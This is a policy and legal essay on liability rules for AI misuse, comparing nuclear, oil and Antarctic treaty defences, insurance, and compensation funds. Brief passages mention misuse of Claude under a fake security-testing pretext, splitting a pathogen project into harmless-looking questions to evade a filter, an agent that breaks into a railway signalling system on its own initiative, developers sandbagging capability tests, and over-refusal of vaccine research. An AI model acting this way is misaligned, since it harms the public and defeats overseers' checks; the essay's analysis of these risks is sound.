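Most people think we are responsible for our own choices, including careless ones, but not for what strangers decide to do. If a man uses a model to poison a city's water, it seems that he, not the developer, should pay, because only he chose to kill.

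In practice, a terrorist will not pay for the harm he causes. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that terrorists are unlikely to have enough assets within a court's reach, so liability neither compensates their victims nor deters them. Somebody innocent will therefore bear the loss under any rule, and if the treaty excuses the developer, it will be the victims.

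The Paris commentary's principle that operators can take precautions and victims cannot is a reason to make the developer, rather than the victims, bear the loss. A developer also earns money from the activity and can spread the cost across its customers. A $2 billion loss comes to $20 each when spread across 100 million paying customers, but $10 million each if 200 bereaved families bear it.

The point about precautions fits some victims of AI misuse better than others. Nobody can prepare for a virus that does not exist yet, but a company that has not updated its software for two years could probably have stopped an AI-assisted break-in more cheaply than the developer could. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that in biology the developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows what the project is for, and the laboratory controls the experiment, so none of them sees the whole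 risk. Like the Paris Convention, an AI convention could let a court reduce the payment to a victim who was grossly negligent. If that victim were a hospital, its patients would keep their claims in full.

The developer's fairness argument is strongest when the model contributed very little. If the poisoner could have found the same facts in a textbook in an afternoon, making the developer pay for 200 deaths seems disproportionate. But it would seem just as disproportionate if a careless chemist had caused the deaths by accident. The treaty should therefore hold developers liable only if the model made a real difference, whether or not anyone meant to do harm.

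### Whether liability would change what developers do

One purpose of liability is to make companies take precautions. If an operator cannot prevent an attack, making it pay only raises its costs, which is a reason to allow it a defence. But AI developers can prevent a good deal of misuse, and this reason does not apply to misuse they can prevent.

AI developers decide how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, who may use its riskiest abilities, how many people review suspicious accounts, and how well they guard the weights. They can also keep a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to vetted users (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

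Suppose a developer could check the identity of everyone who asks its model for detailed help with pathogens, at a cost of $30 million a year. Without the checks, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody misuses the model and does $10 billion of damage. The checks halve that chance. They also catch some careless researchers, which cuts the annual chance of an equally costly accident from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent. Expected damage falls by $50 million a year for misuse and $2 million for accidents, so the checks are well worth $30 million to society. Whether they are worth it to the developer depends on the liability rule:

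| Rule for misuse | What the checks save the developer each year | Does it pay $30 million for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer never liable | $2 million | No |
| Developer liable only if better safeguards would have prevented the damage | $52 million | Yes |
| Developer always liable, no cap | $52 million | Yes |
| Developer always liable, $1 billion cap on all claims | $5.2 million | No |

Installing the checks saves the developer money only if it is liable for at least some misuse. A clause like the one in the oil treaties works as well as full liability here, because a developer that skips the checks must pay for the disasters they would have stopped. But the court must know about the checks and judge what they would have done, which it cannot do for a safeguard nobody has invented yet. Under full liability, the developer still faces $50 million a year of expected misuse claims after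 it installs the checks, so it has a reason to look for better safeguards or build a less dangerous model.

The cap on liability matters as much as the defence. With these numbers, the checks would cost the developer more than they saved it unless the cap was at least nearly $6 billion. A developer that would go bankrupt at $1 billion has the same weak incentive, even if the law sets no cap. Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for victims' losses, to deal with disasters too large to insure. A developer whose model helped with a small poisoning that could easily have killed thousands might then pay for some of the risk of the larger disaster while it still had the money.

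Insurance can also weaken the incentive. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the checks, the developer saves nothing by installing them. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers closely. But a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced.

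The deterrence argument supports a war defence better than a defence for misuse in general. If the checks only cut a foreign intelligence service's chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, they would save $1 million a year, and no liability rule would make them worth buying for that purpose. But state hackers do not always need exceptional skill. The Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 began by pretending to test clients' security, and developers can learn to recognise this kind of trick.

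### Why insurers exclude war

Liability conventions make insurance compulsory, so if insurers refuse to cover war, an operator that had to insure against it might have to close. Excusing the operator from liability for war damage avoids this.

Insurers have good reasons to refuse to cover war damage. If a company insures 100,000 houses and one in a thousand burns down each year, it can expect about 100 fires a year and will rarely see more than 130. An air raid could burn 5,000 houses in one night. Records of past fires do not help the insurer estimate the chance of a raid, because raids depend on what governments decide.

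In December 1936, after bombers had attacked cities in Ethiopia and Spain, Lloyd's officials and the British Insurance Association agreed to drop war and civil war from standard fire cover, according to the catastrophe-modelling firm RMS (2019). A London exclusion from January 1938, which the Insurance Journal quotes, applies to losses that war causes "directly or indirectly", so it is much broader than the nuclear treaties' war clause.

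Lloyd's still describes war as "nearly uninsurable" in *Geopolitical conflict*, although companies can sometimes buy separate war cover. Shipowners buy it routinely, because an insurer can raise the price for a dangerous voyage or cancel at short notice, and a ship, unlike a reactor, can go elsewhere.

Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction raises similar difficulties. Most property and liability policies exclude or tightly limit cover for it, according to *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), a joint report by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, and IFTRIP, an association of national terrorism pools. The report cites a database that records 453 deaths from such attacks by non-state groups between 1990 and 2023. That average of about 13 deaths a year would be useless for pricing the risk of an engineered pandemic.

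### How nuclear operators stayed insured after 2001

The insurers' refusal did not give nuclear operators a terrorism defence. Nuclear insurers helped to negotiate the revised Paris and Vienna conventions and warned that some proposals might be uninsurable (Reitsma 2004, *Paris and Vienna Nuclear Liability Conventions*). After September 11 they worried most about simultaneous attacks on several plants. The British liability limit was then £140 million, so attacks on five sites could have cost insurers £700 million.

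Tetley, who worked for a British nuclear insurer, describes what followed. Insurers in several countries unsuccessfully lobbied the negotiators revising the Paris Convention, so British insurers gave notice that they would withdraw cover. Nuclear plants cannot keep their licences without insurance, so they had two months to find new cover or shut down. The insurers extended their cover by two months, and the government agreed to share the risk just before the cover expired. Plants continued to get full liability policies but paid a separate premium for terrorism. Insurers and the government shared that premium and the exposure. The operators remained liable to victims.

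Britain later used a similar method for the injury claims that the 2004 protocol allowed between ten and thirty years after an accident. UKGI, which manages the British government's stakes in companies, writes that commercial insurers could not fully cover this risk, so the government sells operators an indemnity. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Insurance* (2020) includes a plan for this kind of cover that bases the premium on conservative assumptions because there are no actual claims to go by. A government can therefore price a risk without good data, though the price may be wrong.

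AI developers might not get the same help. British reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2001, so the government could hardly let them close, but it might be willing to let an AI company take its model offline for a few months.

### State-backed terrorism insurance

The best-known terrorism insurance schemes are Britain's Pool Re and the programme that the US Congress created in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

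**Pool Re** was set up in 1993, after an IRA bomb in London's financial district the year before caused more than £450 million of damage and insurers realised that such attacks could bankrupt some of them. Member insurers pay the first part of any terrorism loss themselves and claim the rest from a pool funded by their premiums. If the pool runs out, the Treasury lends it the shortfall. The scheme at first covered only fire and explosion, but added chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in 2003 and physical damage from cyber terrorism in 2018. It insures commercial property and lost business, not what a company owes to people it has injured.

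The American programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on most commercial policies, including general liability. After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. If the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million. The government would pay $400 million, some of which it may have to recover through surcharges on policyholders. Total cover is limited to $100 billion a year.

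The American programme generally excludes acts that are part of a war declared by Congress, which last declared one in 1942. This exclusion is much narrower than the war clause in the liability treaties. But the programme also leaves out most professional liability policies, under which many claims against AI companies would fall.

The programme also partly addresses the complaint that insurers have no data on AI disasters. Insurers must estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting this exercise to AI. The adapted exercise would estimate how much insurers could lose, but not how likely the loss is.

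In 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on how the programme should treat cyber losses. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, answered that the market alone was unlikely to solve the problem of one attack hitting thousands of organisations, or to solve it fast enough.

### Insurers withdraw from AI

In November 2025 the press reported that the American insurer W. R. Berkley planned to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, the exclusion might deny cover to a warehouse owner sued by neighbours over a fire that an arsonist had planned with a chatbot. In January 2026 a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wordings for much of the American industry.

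Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and regulators approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. (Fathom, a nonprofit that wants licensed bodies to verify AI systems, funded Allen's paper, which recommends such bodies.) An insurer that gets permission may not use it, and AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. But Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that in November the exclusions were still spreading and most insurance brokers' clients had not checked their policies. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini,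 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Leading AI developers can buy only modest insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist insurers offer $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. OpenAI's cover would pay for no more than about 0.3 per cent of that.

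Allen attributes the insurers' caution partly to the risk that one defect in a popular model could harm thousands of companies at once. Losses from false AI output have also ranged from C$812, for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to many millions of dollars. And underwriters often cannot examine the models, especially those that developers restrict for safety reasons.

These reasons apply to accidents at least as much as to misuse. A defect in a model can cause losses in many places on the same day, whereas a poisoning in one city does not make a poisoning in another much more likely. Computer worms and pathogens are exceptions because they spread. Insurability therefore cannot justify excusing developers for misuse but not for accidents, and excusing them for both would leave the convention with little to cover.

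The shortage of insurance may also be temporary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected that a specialist market would probably grow as it did for cyber risks. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature. Until an AI market does the same, a convention could accept other security, as the Paris Convention does by letting operators use guarantees or liquid assets. The largest developers could set aside far more than $300 million.

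The insurability argument is stronger for war, which insurers have excluded from ordinary policies for ninety years. But a state guarantee, like the one Germany gives its nuclear operators, can cover the uninsured risk without taking away the victims' claim.

### The case against strict liability for misuse

Even if these arguments for the defences are weak, making developers pay for all misuse could do harm of its own.

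Removing the defence for deliberate misuse would probably do the most harm to open release. A developer that publishes its model's weights would owe compensation for crimes it could no longer prevent. Many developers would stop publishing capable models. Hospitals that run models on their own computers to protect patient records would have fewer to choose from, as would academics who study how models work. The public might gain little safety, because developers in countries outside the treaty could still publish models that anyone could download.

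Supporters of liability can answer that a developer should count the expected harm before it releases an open model, because it cannot undo the release. That argument is persuasive for a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, but not for one that translates court documents. A convention could cover only models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities, which would exempt most open models, but somebody would have to keep the test up to date.

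Small developers might be unable to afford the insurance. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry but argues that frontier AI tends towards monopoly anyway, which does not help small companies. A better answer is to follow the Paris Convention, which sets a lower minimum for low-risk installations, such as small research reactors, so that they do not have to buy insurance they do not need. If the damage exceeds that minimum, the state pays the difference, up to the ordinary treaty amount. Because the reduction depends on the danger rather than the size of the company, a small firm with a very dangerous model would still need full cover. That seems right, since its victims would be harmed just as badly.

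Perhaps the most serious problem is that developers would become too cautious. A developer earns a few thousand dollars in fees if its model helps a laboratory design a vaccine that saves 10,000 lives, but could owe billions if the model helps a poisoner. Its safest course is to refuse nearly all questions about dangerous viruses, including those from vaccine researchers. A liability cap reduces this problem but also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Vetted access for known laboratories is a better solution, though it takes time and may exclude researchers in poorer countries.

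Finally, **states might refuse to join**. Most potential victims live in countries with no leading AI developer, and the few countries that have one would expose their own companies to foreign claims by joining. The Paris Convention's members had a similar worry about newcomers, so for a few years they let states that had joined since 1999 set their operators' liability at €350 million, half the normal minimum.

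The existing treaties suggest that liability for deliberate attacks does not by itself stop states from joining. The Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions hold operators liable for terrorism and are in force, while the Antarctic annex exempts operators and was still not in force after twenty years. But the nuclear conventions also protected reactor suppliers, which exporting countries badly wanted. The United States and China would probably want similar protection for their AI companies, such as a firm cap on claims, before they accepted liability for what criminals do with the models.

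## Who pays when the operator is excused

A successful defence frees the operator from liability, but the victim still bears the loss and may be able to recover it elsewhere. The oil industry finances a fund that pays for damage caused by sabotage but not by war. The nuclear treaties have funds too, but these pay only if the operator is liable. The victim of a nuclear accident caused by an act of war can therefore seek compensation only from the attacker or from a government willing to help.

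### The oil industry's fund

Suppose a saboteur blows open a well-guarded tanker, and the oil ruins a fishing village's nets. The shipowner owes nothing because it proves that the saboteur wholly caused the damage. The villagers can then claim from the 1992 Fund, an intergovernmental body set up in 1996. It pays when a defence excuses the owner, when the owner and its insurer cannot pay, or when the damage exceeds the owner's liability cap.

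IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) gives the limit on compensation as 203 million SDRs per incident (about $277 million at the 2020 exchange rate). This includes anything the owner or its insurer pays, so when the owner is excused, the fund pays the whole amount. Countries can also join a supplementary fund, created in 2003, that raises the total to 750 million SDRs, or about $1 billion.

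Shipowners and their insurers pay first, and oil buyers pay the rest. *IOPC conventions* explains that anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year must contribute.

The 1992 Fund also pays if the owner's defence is a grave natural disaster or the authorities' neglect of navigational aids, two other grounds that IOPC Funds (2025) lists. According to IOPC Funds' *Claims information pack*, the fund does not pay for damage from war, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, or for spills from warships. If a navy had attacked the tanker in wartime, the villagers would get nothing from the owner or the fund.

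The *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* frees the fund from paying only if "it proves" that war caused the damage, so the fund must pay if nobody can establish who attacked the ship or why. Claimants have to show that the oil came from a ship, but not which one.

This rule helped Israel in February 2021, when tar washed up along most of its Mediterranean coast. The environment minister blamed a tanker smuggling Iranian oil and called the spill environmental terrorism, but Israel's security agencies did not endorse the accusation. The 1992 Fund treated the incident as a spill from an unknown tanker and agreed to compensate the victims without deciding whether the minister was right.

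### Nuclear funds that depend on the operator

The Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money to the compensation available under the Paris Convention. Under the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention* (2004), the money comes from three sources:

- The operator's insurance or other security covers at least the first €700 million.
- The country where the plant stands pays from there up to €1.2 billion.
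- All the member states together pay the last €300 million, up to a total of €1.5 billion.

The members divide the last layer by a formula weighted 35 per cent to national income and 65 per cent to the thermal power of each country's reactors. A member with a tenth of the group's combined income and no reactors would pay €10.5 million.

If sabotage caused €1 billion of damage and the operator's liability was capped at €700 million, the country where the plant stands would pay the other €300 million. But the convention applies only to damage for which an operator "is liable under the Paris Convention". If an artillery shell caused the same damage, the war clause would excuse the operator and none of the three layers of compensation would pay.

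Germany may be an exception, because its reservation lets it hold operators liable for war damage. Other members could object that this liability comes from German law rather than from the Paris Convention. They could also cite the rule that a country may go beyond the two treaties only if this costs the other members nothing. Germany has closed all its power reactors, so the question is unlikely to arise.

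The IAEA's Convention on Supplementary Compensation has the same gap, because it covers only damage for which an operator is liable under the Paris Convention, the Vienna Convention or equivalent national law. The country where the plant stands must make at least 300 million SDRs available. The members then contribute 300 SDRs for each megawatt of thermal power, or 900,000 SDRs for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. They also contribute a further tenth of that total, divided according to their UN budget shares. If the members had 625,000 megawatts between them, they would contribute about 206 million SDRs, or $282 million, before limits on individual countries' shares.

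| Fund | Deliberate attack by an outsider in peacetime | Act of war | Total available per incident | Who finances it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 oil fund | Pays, even if the shipowner is excused | Pays nothing | 203 million SDRs, including the owner's share | Companies that receive oil by sea |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | Pays, because the operator is liable | Pays nothing | €1.5 billion, including the operator's share | Member governments |
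| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | Pays, because the operator is liable | Pays nothing | At least 300 million SDRs, plus members' contributions | Member governments |

An AI treaty that combined the oil treaties' third-party intent clause with a nuclear-style fund would be worse for victims than either model. The clause would excuse the developer after a deliberate attack, and the fund would then pay nothing because it only supplements the developer's liability.

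### What ordinary law leaves

According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, a nuclear operator excused by the war clause is not liable under ordinary law either. Victims can then claim only against an individual who meant to cause the damage.

"Individual" most naturally means a human being, so the Paris Convention probably does not allow a claim against the company that made the shell. The officer who ordered the strike would have a further defence in state immunity. In *Jones v Saudi Arabia* (2006), the House of Lords held that Saudi officials accused of torture shared their state's immunity from civil claims in English courts. Since that immunity extends to claims of torture, it very probably extends to claims over an artillery order.

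The oil convention allows claims against more people. It protects the crew, the pilot, the charterer and the salvors, but not an outside attacker or a company that helped one. An AI convention could likewise let victims sue a hacking firm that rented its tools to a government.

### Claims against the attacking state

The nuclear treaties do not prevent claims between governments. Article XV of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, for example, preserves its members' rights under general international law. A state that breaks international law must repair the damage it causes, but usually only the victim's government can bring the claim. That government must also find a court whose jurisdiction the attacking state has accepted.

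In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda had unlawfully invaded Congo during the war that began in 1998. The two governments could not agree on compensation, so in 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Congolese state $325 million in five annual instalments. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

In July 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Israeli aircraft bombed the fuel tanks of the Jiyeh power station, about 30 kilometres south of Beirut. Some 15,000 tonnes of fuel oil fouled about 150 kilometres of the Lebanese coast, and some drifted to Syria. The oil pollution conventions did not apply, because the oil came from tanks on land. They would not have covered a wartime spill from a tanker either, because war excuses both the shipowner and the 1992 Fund.

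The UN General Assembly asked Israel that December to compensate Lebanon, and it has repeated the request in most years since. In 2014 it put the damage at $856.4 million. Israel, which regards the resolutions as one-sided, has never paid. The resolutions are not binding, and the UN's trust fund for the restoration work depends on voluntary donations.

If a state used an AI model to attack another country's hospitals, that country's government would be in much the same position as Lebanon, but it would have more trouble proving its case. States usually deny cyber-attacks, whereas Israel did not deny bombing Jiyeh.

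### How Iraq came to pay

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf. In April 1991 the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for all direct loss from the invasion, including environmental damage. It then set up the UN Compensation Commission to decide and pay claims.

The commission received about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants and made the last payment in January 2022. It paid people before companies and governments, and processed the smallest claims in bulk. Someone who had fled Kuwait or Iraq could receive a fixed $2,500 with little more than proof that they had left.

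Environmental claims did worse. Governments asked for about $85 billion and received $5.3 billion, partly because many could not show how much of the damage the war had caused. Panels also rejected some restoration projects as excessive. The awards still covered monitoring and the restoration of deserts and coasts, which most treaties of the time hardly addressed.

The commission's money came from Iraq's oil proceeds. Its share was at first 30 per cent, but the Security Council later cut it to 25 per cent and, in 2003, to 5 per cent. Iraq refused the UN's terms for exporting oil until 1996, so the commission had little to distribute in its first five years.

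Payment was possible mainly because the Security Council could control Iraq's oil income. Iraq had lost the war, accepted the ceasefire terms and could not legally export oil without the UN's permission. No permanent member of the council vetoed the arrangement. The council had also already decided that Iraq was liable, so claimants only had to prove their losses and a direct link to the invasion of Kuwait.

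The commission accepted claims for losses from military operations by either side. A Kuwaiti shopkeeper did not have to show whether an Iraqi shell or an American bomb had destroyed the shop, because Iraq was liable for both. The rule avoided millions of disputes over evidence. It was harsh on Iraq, whose people were living under sanctions while the state paid compensation for decisions they had no say in.

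### Ukraine's register, commission and missing fund

Russia can veto any Security Council resolution against it, so Ukraine and its allies are building a compensation system without the council. Claims go first to the Register of Damage, which opened for applications in April 2024. By the end of September 2026, it had opened all 43 categories of claim, received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). The number of claims received had reached 210,000 by late November, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026).

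A claims commission, rather than the register, will decide how much each claimant should receive. States agreed to create it in the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025). The commission can start work once the convention has 25 ratifications and enough money. By 1 October 2026, 40 countries and the EU had signed the convention, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). About ten more had told Ukraine that they would ratify soon. The German parliament approved the convention later that month.

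The third part of the system, a fund to pay the awards, does not exist. Ukrinform's *Council of Europe publishes draft convention on creating claims commission for Ukraine* notes that the draft convention only left open the possibility of adding one. The obvious source of money is the roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022, but using them without Russia's consent is legally contentious. In December 2025 EU leaders put off a plan to use the reserves to finance a loan to Ukraine and agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

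Ukraine's allies have therefore copied the Iraqi model's system for administering claims, but not its funding from oil revenue, because Russia still sells its own oil. A peace settlement could release the reserves to pay claims, though Russia would surely resist that. Until then, recording a claim does little more than preserve evidence.

The system would also miss many victims of cyber-attacks. The commission will consider losses from Russia's wrongful acts "in or against Ukraine" since 24 February 2022, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. NotPetya struck in 2017, so its victims' losses came too early. The German wind farm operators who lost their satellite links on the first day of the invasion meet the date requirement, but the register accepts only damage on Ukrainian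 territory.

### When governments pay for someone else's attack

Governments sometimes compensate victims without waiting for the attacker to pay. Eleven days after September 11, the US Congress created a fund for people injured in the attacks and for the families of the dead. By mid-2004 it had paid more than $7 billion to about 5,560 claimants, averaging about $2 million for each death. Claimants had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and 97 per cent of the eligible families accepted. They did not have to prove who had organised the hijackings or that the airlines were at fault.

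The families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received nothing from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, although their losses were just as great. Congress created the fund in the same law that rescued the airlines, and it might not have acted so quickly otherwise. Victims abroad have even less reason to expect similar compensation from the AI developer's government.

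Whether Ukraine has a legal duty to pay for nuclear damage when the war clause excuses the operator is disputed. In *Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues (2026) argue that when armed conflict exempts the operator, "state intervention becomes mandatory". They reason that the public shares the benefits of nuclear power and should share its risks, that only a government can raise enough money after a disaster, and that states have a general duty to protect people.

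Luhaibi and colleagues cite weak legal authority for the duty. They rely on Article 8(1) of the amended Vienna Convention, but it only lets the law of the competent court govern the nature and extent of compensation and does not make a state liable. They also cite Article 7(1), which requires the state to supply money when the operator's insurance is inadequate, but only for claims established against the operator. That excludes claims defeated by the war clause. Article 10 of Ukraine's liability law, as they describe it, covers an operator without enough assets, so it too applies only when the operator is liable. They also report that before 1997 negotiators discussed making states liable in place of operators but did not change the treaty.

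Luhaibi and colleagues discuss opposing scholars, who argue that governments do not automatically compensate the victims of explosives factories or gas plants, and that licensing an activity regulates it without committing the government to pay for accidents. These scholars see disaster relief as an act of solidarity that a government may offer or withhold. Luhaibi and colleagues find this less persuasive because a nuclear accident can be so large. The potential scale is a good reason for Ukraine to legislate, but it does not show that Ukraine already has a duty to compensate victims.

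A victim might do better under human rights law. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little. But a state is liable here for its own failures, and it would be hard to find such a failure by Ukraine if a Russian missile hit the Zaporizhzhia plant despite everything Ukraine could do.

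Making an invaded country pay its neighbours for damage caused by the invader's missile is also somewhat perverse. If a wider group of countries shared the cost under a formula like the Brussels one, the invaded country, which is least able to afford it, would pay less.

### Designing a fund for AI

An AI fund would need contributors, a rule for when it pays out, and a limit on how much it pays.

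Only a few companies develop the most capable models. If five of them financed the fund equally and a disaster bankrupted one, the fund would lose a fifth of its income just when victims needed it. The oil fund avoids this problem by charging the many companies that receive oil. An AI fund could similarly charge cloud providers and large business customers as well as developers.

A levy on revenue is easy to calculate but would collect little from a company that gives its model's weights away. An AI fund could instead adapt the Brussels formula, which bases most of each country's share on its reactors and the rest on its wealth. Part of each developer's contribution could depend on how its models perform in tests for dangerous capabilities, and the rest on its revenue. Developers would have an incentive to make their models do badly in those tests, so an independent body would have to run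 them.

Luhaibi and colleagues explain that American reactor operators pay nothing into their industry's shared layer of cover until an accident happens. That suits power companies whose reactors run for decades. AI companies may merge, fail or move abroad within a few years, so their fund should collect a reserve in advance and charge more after a disaster.

Private contributors will resist paying for war damage, and they can argue that war is the state's responsibility. Governments could finance a separate layer of compensation for it. Without one, an AI fund that excluded war damage, as the oil fund does, would leave the victims of a state's attack with only a claim against that state, like Lebanon's.

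The fund should pay once victims show that a covered AI system caused their loss and the developer, for whatever reason, has not paid within a fixed period, such as six months. The fund could then take over the victims' claims and argue with the developer about whether the attack was war, terrorism or ordinary crime. That dispute could take years without delaying the victims' compensation. The 2009 aviation convention uses a similar trigger for its fund, defining the attacker's act rather than the attacker's identity or motive.

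Showing that an AI system was involved will often be harder than identifying tanker oil on a beach. A chemist can usually tell crude oil from other pollution, but a skilled programmer can write the same malware that a model would. The fund would reject most cyber claims if it required certainty, but it would end up insuring against all cybercrime if suspicion were enough. A workable compromise might be to require developers to search their records when the fund asks, and to presume that AI was involved if a developer refuses or has deleted the records. This would not help with open or stolen models, because the developer has no records of their use.

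A fund that always paid would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent misuse. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation lets the country where a nuclear plant stands recover public money from an operator that was at fault. An AI fund should likewise be able to recover what it paid from a developer with poor safeguards, even if the developer had a defence against the victims' claims.

The fund needs a limit on what it pays for each incident, because contributors will not accept unlimited exposure. It also needs an annual limit, because one model could assist several attacks. Existing limits are far too low. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, roughly 360 times the 1992 Fund's limit.

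When claims exceed its limit, the 1992 Fund pays every claimant the same percentage. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, when the limit was 135 million SDRs, the Fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each established claim. A hotel chain can tolerate that, but someone who needs surgery cannot. The 1997 Vienna text gives priority to claims for death and injury, and an AI fund should do the same. If its limit were $20 billion, and an attack did $8 billion of harm to people and $92 billion to property and businesses, equal treatment would give every claimant 20 cents on the dollar. With priority for people, the injured and bereaved would recover in full, and the other claimants would get about 13 cents on the dollar.

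## What each model clause would cover in eight AI disasters

Clauses written for reactors and tankers can give surprising results when the hazard is an AI model. This section applies five model clauses to the same eight disasters. In every case, the developer is the operator, the convention covers the type of harm, and the victims can show that the AI model played a part.

- **Pathogen:** a terrorist group uses a company's model to make a virus and releases it.
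- **Hospitals:** a criminal gang uses the model to lock the computers of forty hospitals for ransom, and patients die.
- **Peacetime grid:** a government at peace with its neighbour uses the model to shut down the neighbour's power grid in January. Transformers burn out and people freeze to death.
- **Wartime grid:** the same government makes the same attack to support an invasion.
- **Stolen weights:** somebody steals an unreleased model, and an unknown attacker uses it to poison a city's water.
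- **Open weights:** a man with a private grudge strips the safeguards from a published model and uses it to poison a city's water.
- **Agent:** a company tells an agent to speed up its deliveries. The agent breaks into a railway's signalling system on its own initiative, and two trains collide.
- **Data centre:** in a war between states, a missile destroys a data centre. The model that controls a chemical plant stops, and the plant leaks poisonous gas.

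The table's nuclear column uses the revised Paris Convention. Its Antarctic column uses the English text of Annex VI published in the Dutch government's treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Protocol betreffende milieubescherming bij het Verdrag inzake Antarctica*, 2005).

The no-defence column follows Switzerland's nuclear liability statute, the *Kernenergiehaftpflichtgesetz* (Bundesversammlung, 2008), which has been in force since January 2022. It makes nuclear operators liable without limit and expressly includes damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, insurrection and terrorist violence. Unlike Germany, which has a similar rule for war, Switzerland still runs power reactors.

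"Covered" means that the developer owes compensation, "excluded" that a defence frees it, and "disputed" that a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Disaster | Nuclear | Oil | Lugano | Antarctic | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Covered: terrorism is no excuse, "whatever its scale" | Disputed: "wholly caused" | Disputed: "safety measures appropriate" | Excluded: "an act of terrorism" | Covered: terrorism expressly included |
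| Hospitals | Covered: no third-party defence | Disputed: "wholly caused" | Disputed: "safety measures appropriate" | Covered: neither terrorism nor belligerency | Covered: no third-party defence |
| Peacetime grid | Disputed: "armed conflict, hostilities" | Disputed: "hostilities", "wholly caused" | Disputed: "hostilities", "safety measures appropriate" | Disputed: "an act of terrorism" | Covered: hostilities expressly included |
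| Wartime grid | Excluded: "armed conflict" | Excluded: "an act of war" | Excluded: "an act of war" | Covered: not "against the activities of the operator" | Covered: armed conflict expressly included |
| Stolen weights | Covered: the last operator stays liable after a theft | Disputed: "wholly caused" | Disputed: "safety measures appropriate" | Covered: the developer must prove terrorism and cannot | Covered: no third-party defence |
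| Open weights | Covered: no third-party defence | Disputed: "wholly caused" | Disputed: "safety measures appropriate" | Covered: neither terrorism nor belligerency | Covered: no third-party defence |
| Agent | Covered: no listed event | Covered: an agent is not "a third party" | Covered: an agent is not "a third party" | Covered: no listed event | Covered: no defence |
| Data centre | Excluded: "directly due to" armed conflict | Excluded: "resulted from an act of war" | Excluded: "caused by an act of war" | Excluded: belligerency "against the activities of the operator" | Covered: armed conflict expressly included |

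### Misuse under the oil and Lugano clauses

Ten of the twelve disputed cells are in the oil and Lugano columns. Suppose the terrorists in the pathogen case split their project into thirty harmless-looking questions, and the developer's filter checked each question separately. A court could read "wholly caused" in the oil clause in three ways:

- **Narrow liability:** the terrorists' free choice was the whole cause, so the developer owes nothing.
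- **Fault-based liability:** the developer pays if better safeguards, such as a filter that read the whole conversation, would have stopped the group.
- **Broad liability:** the model's help was itself part of the cause, so the developer always pays.

The fault-based reading fits the treaty best, as it did for the shipowner's unlocked valve.

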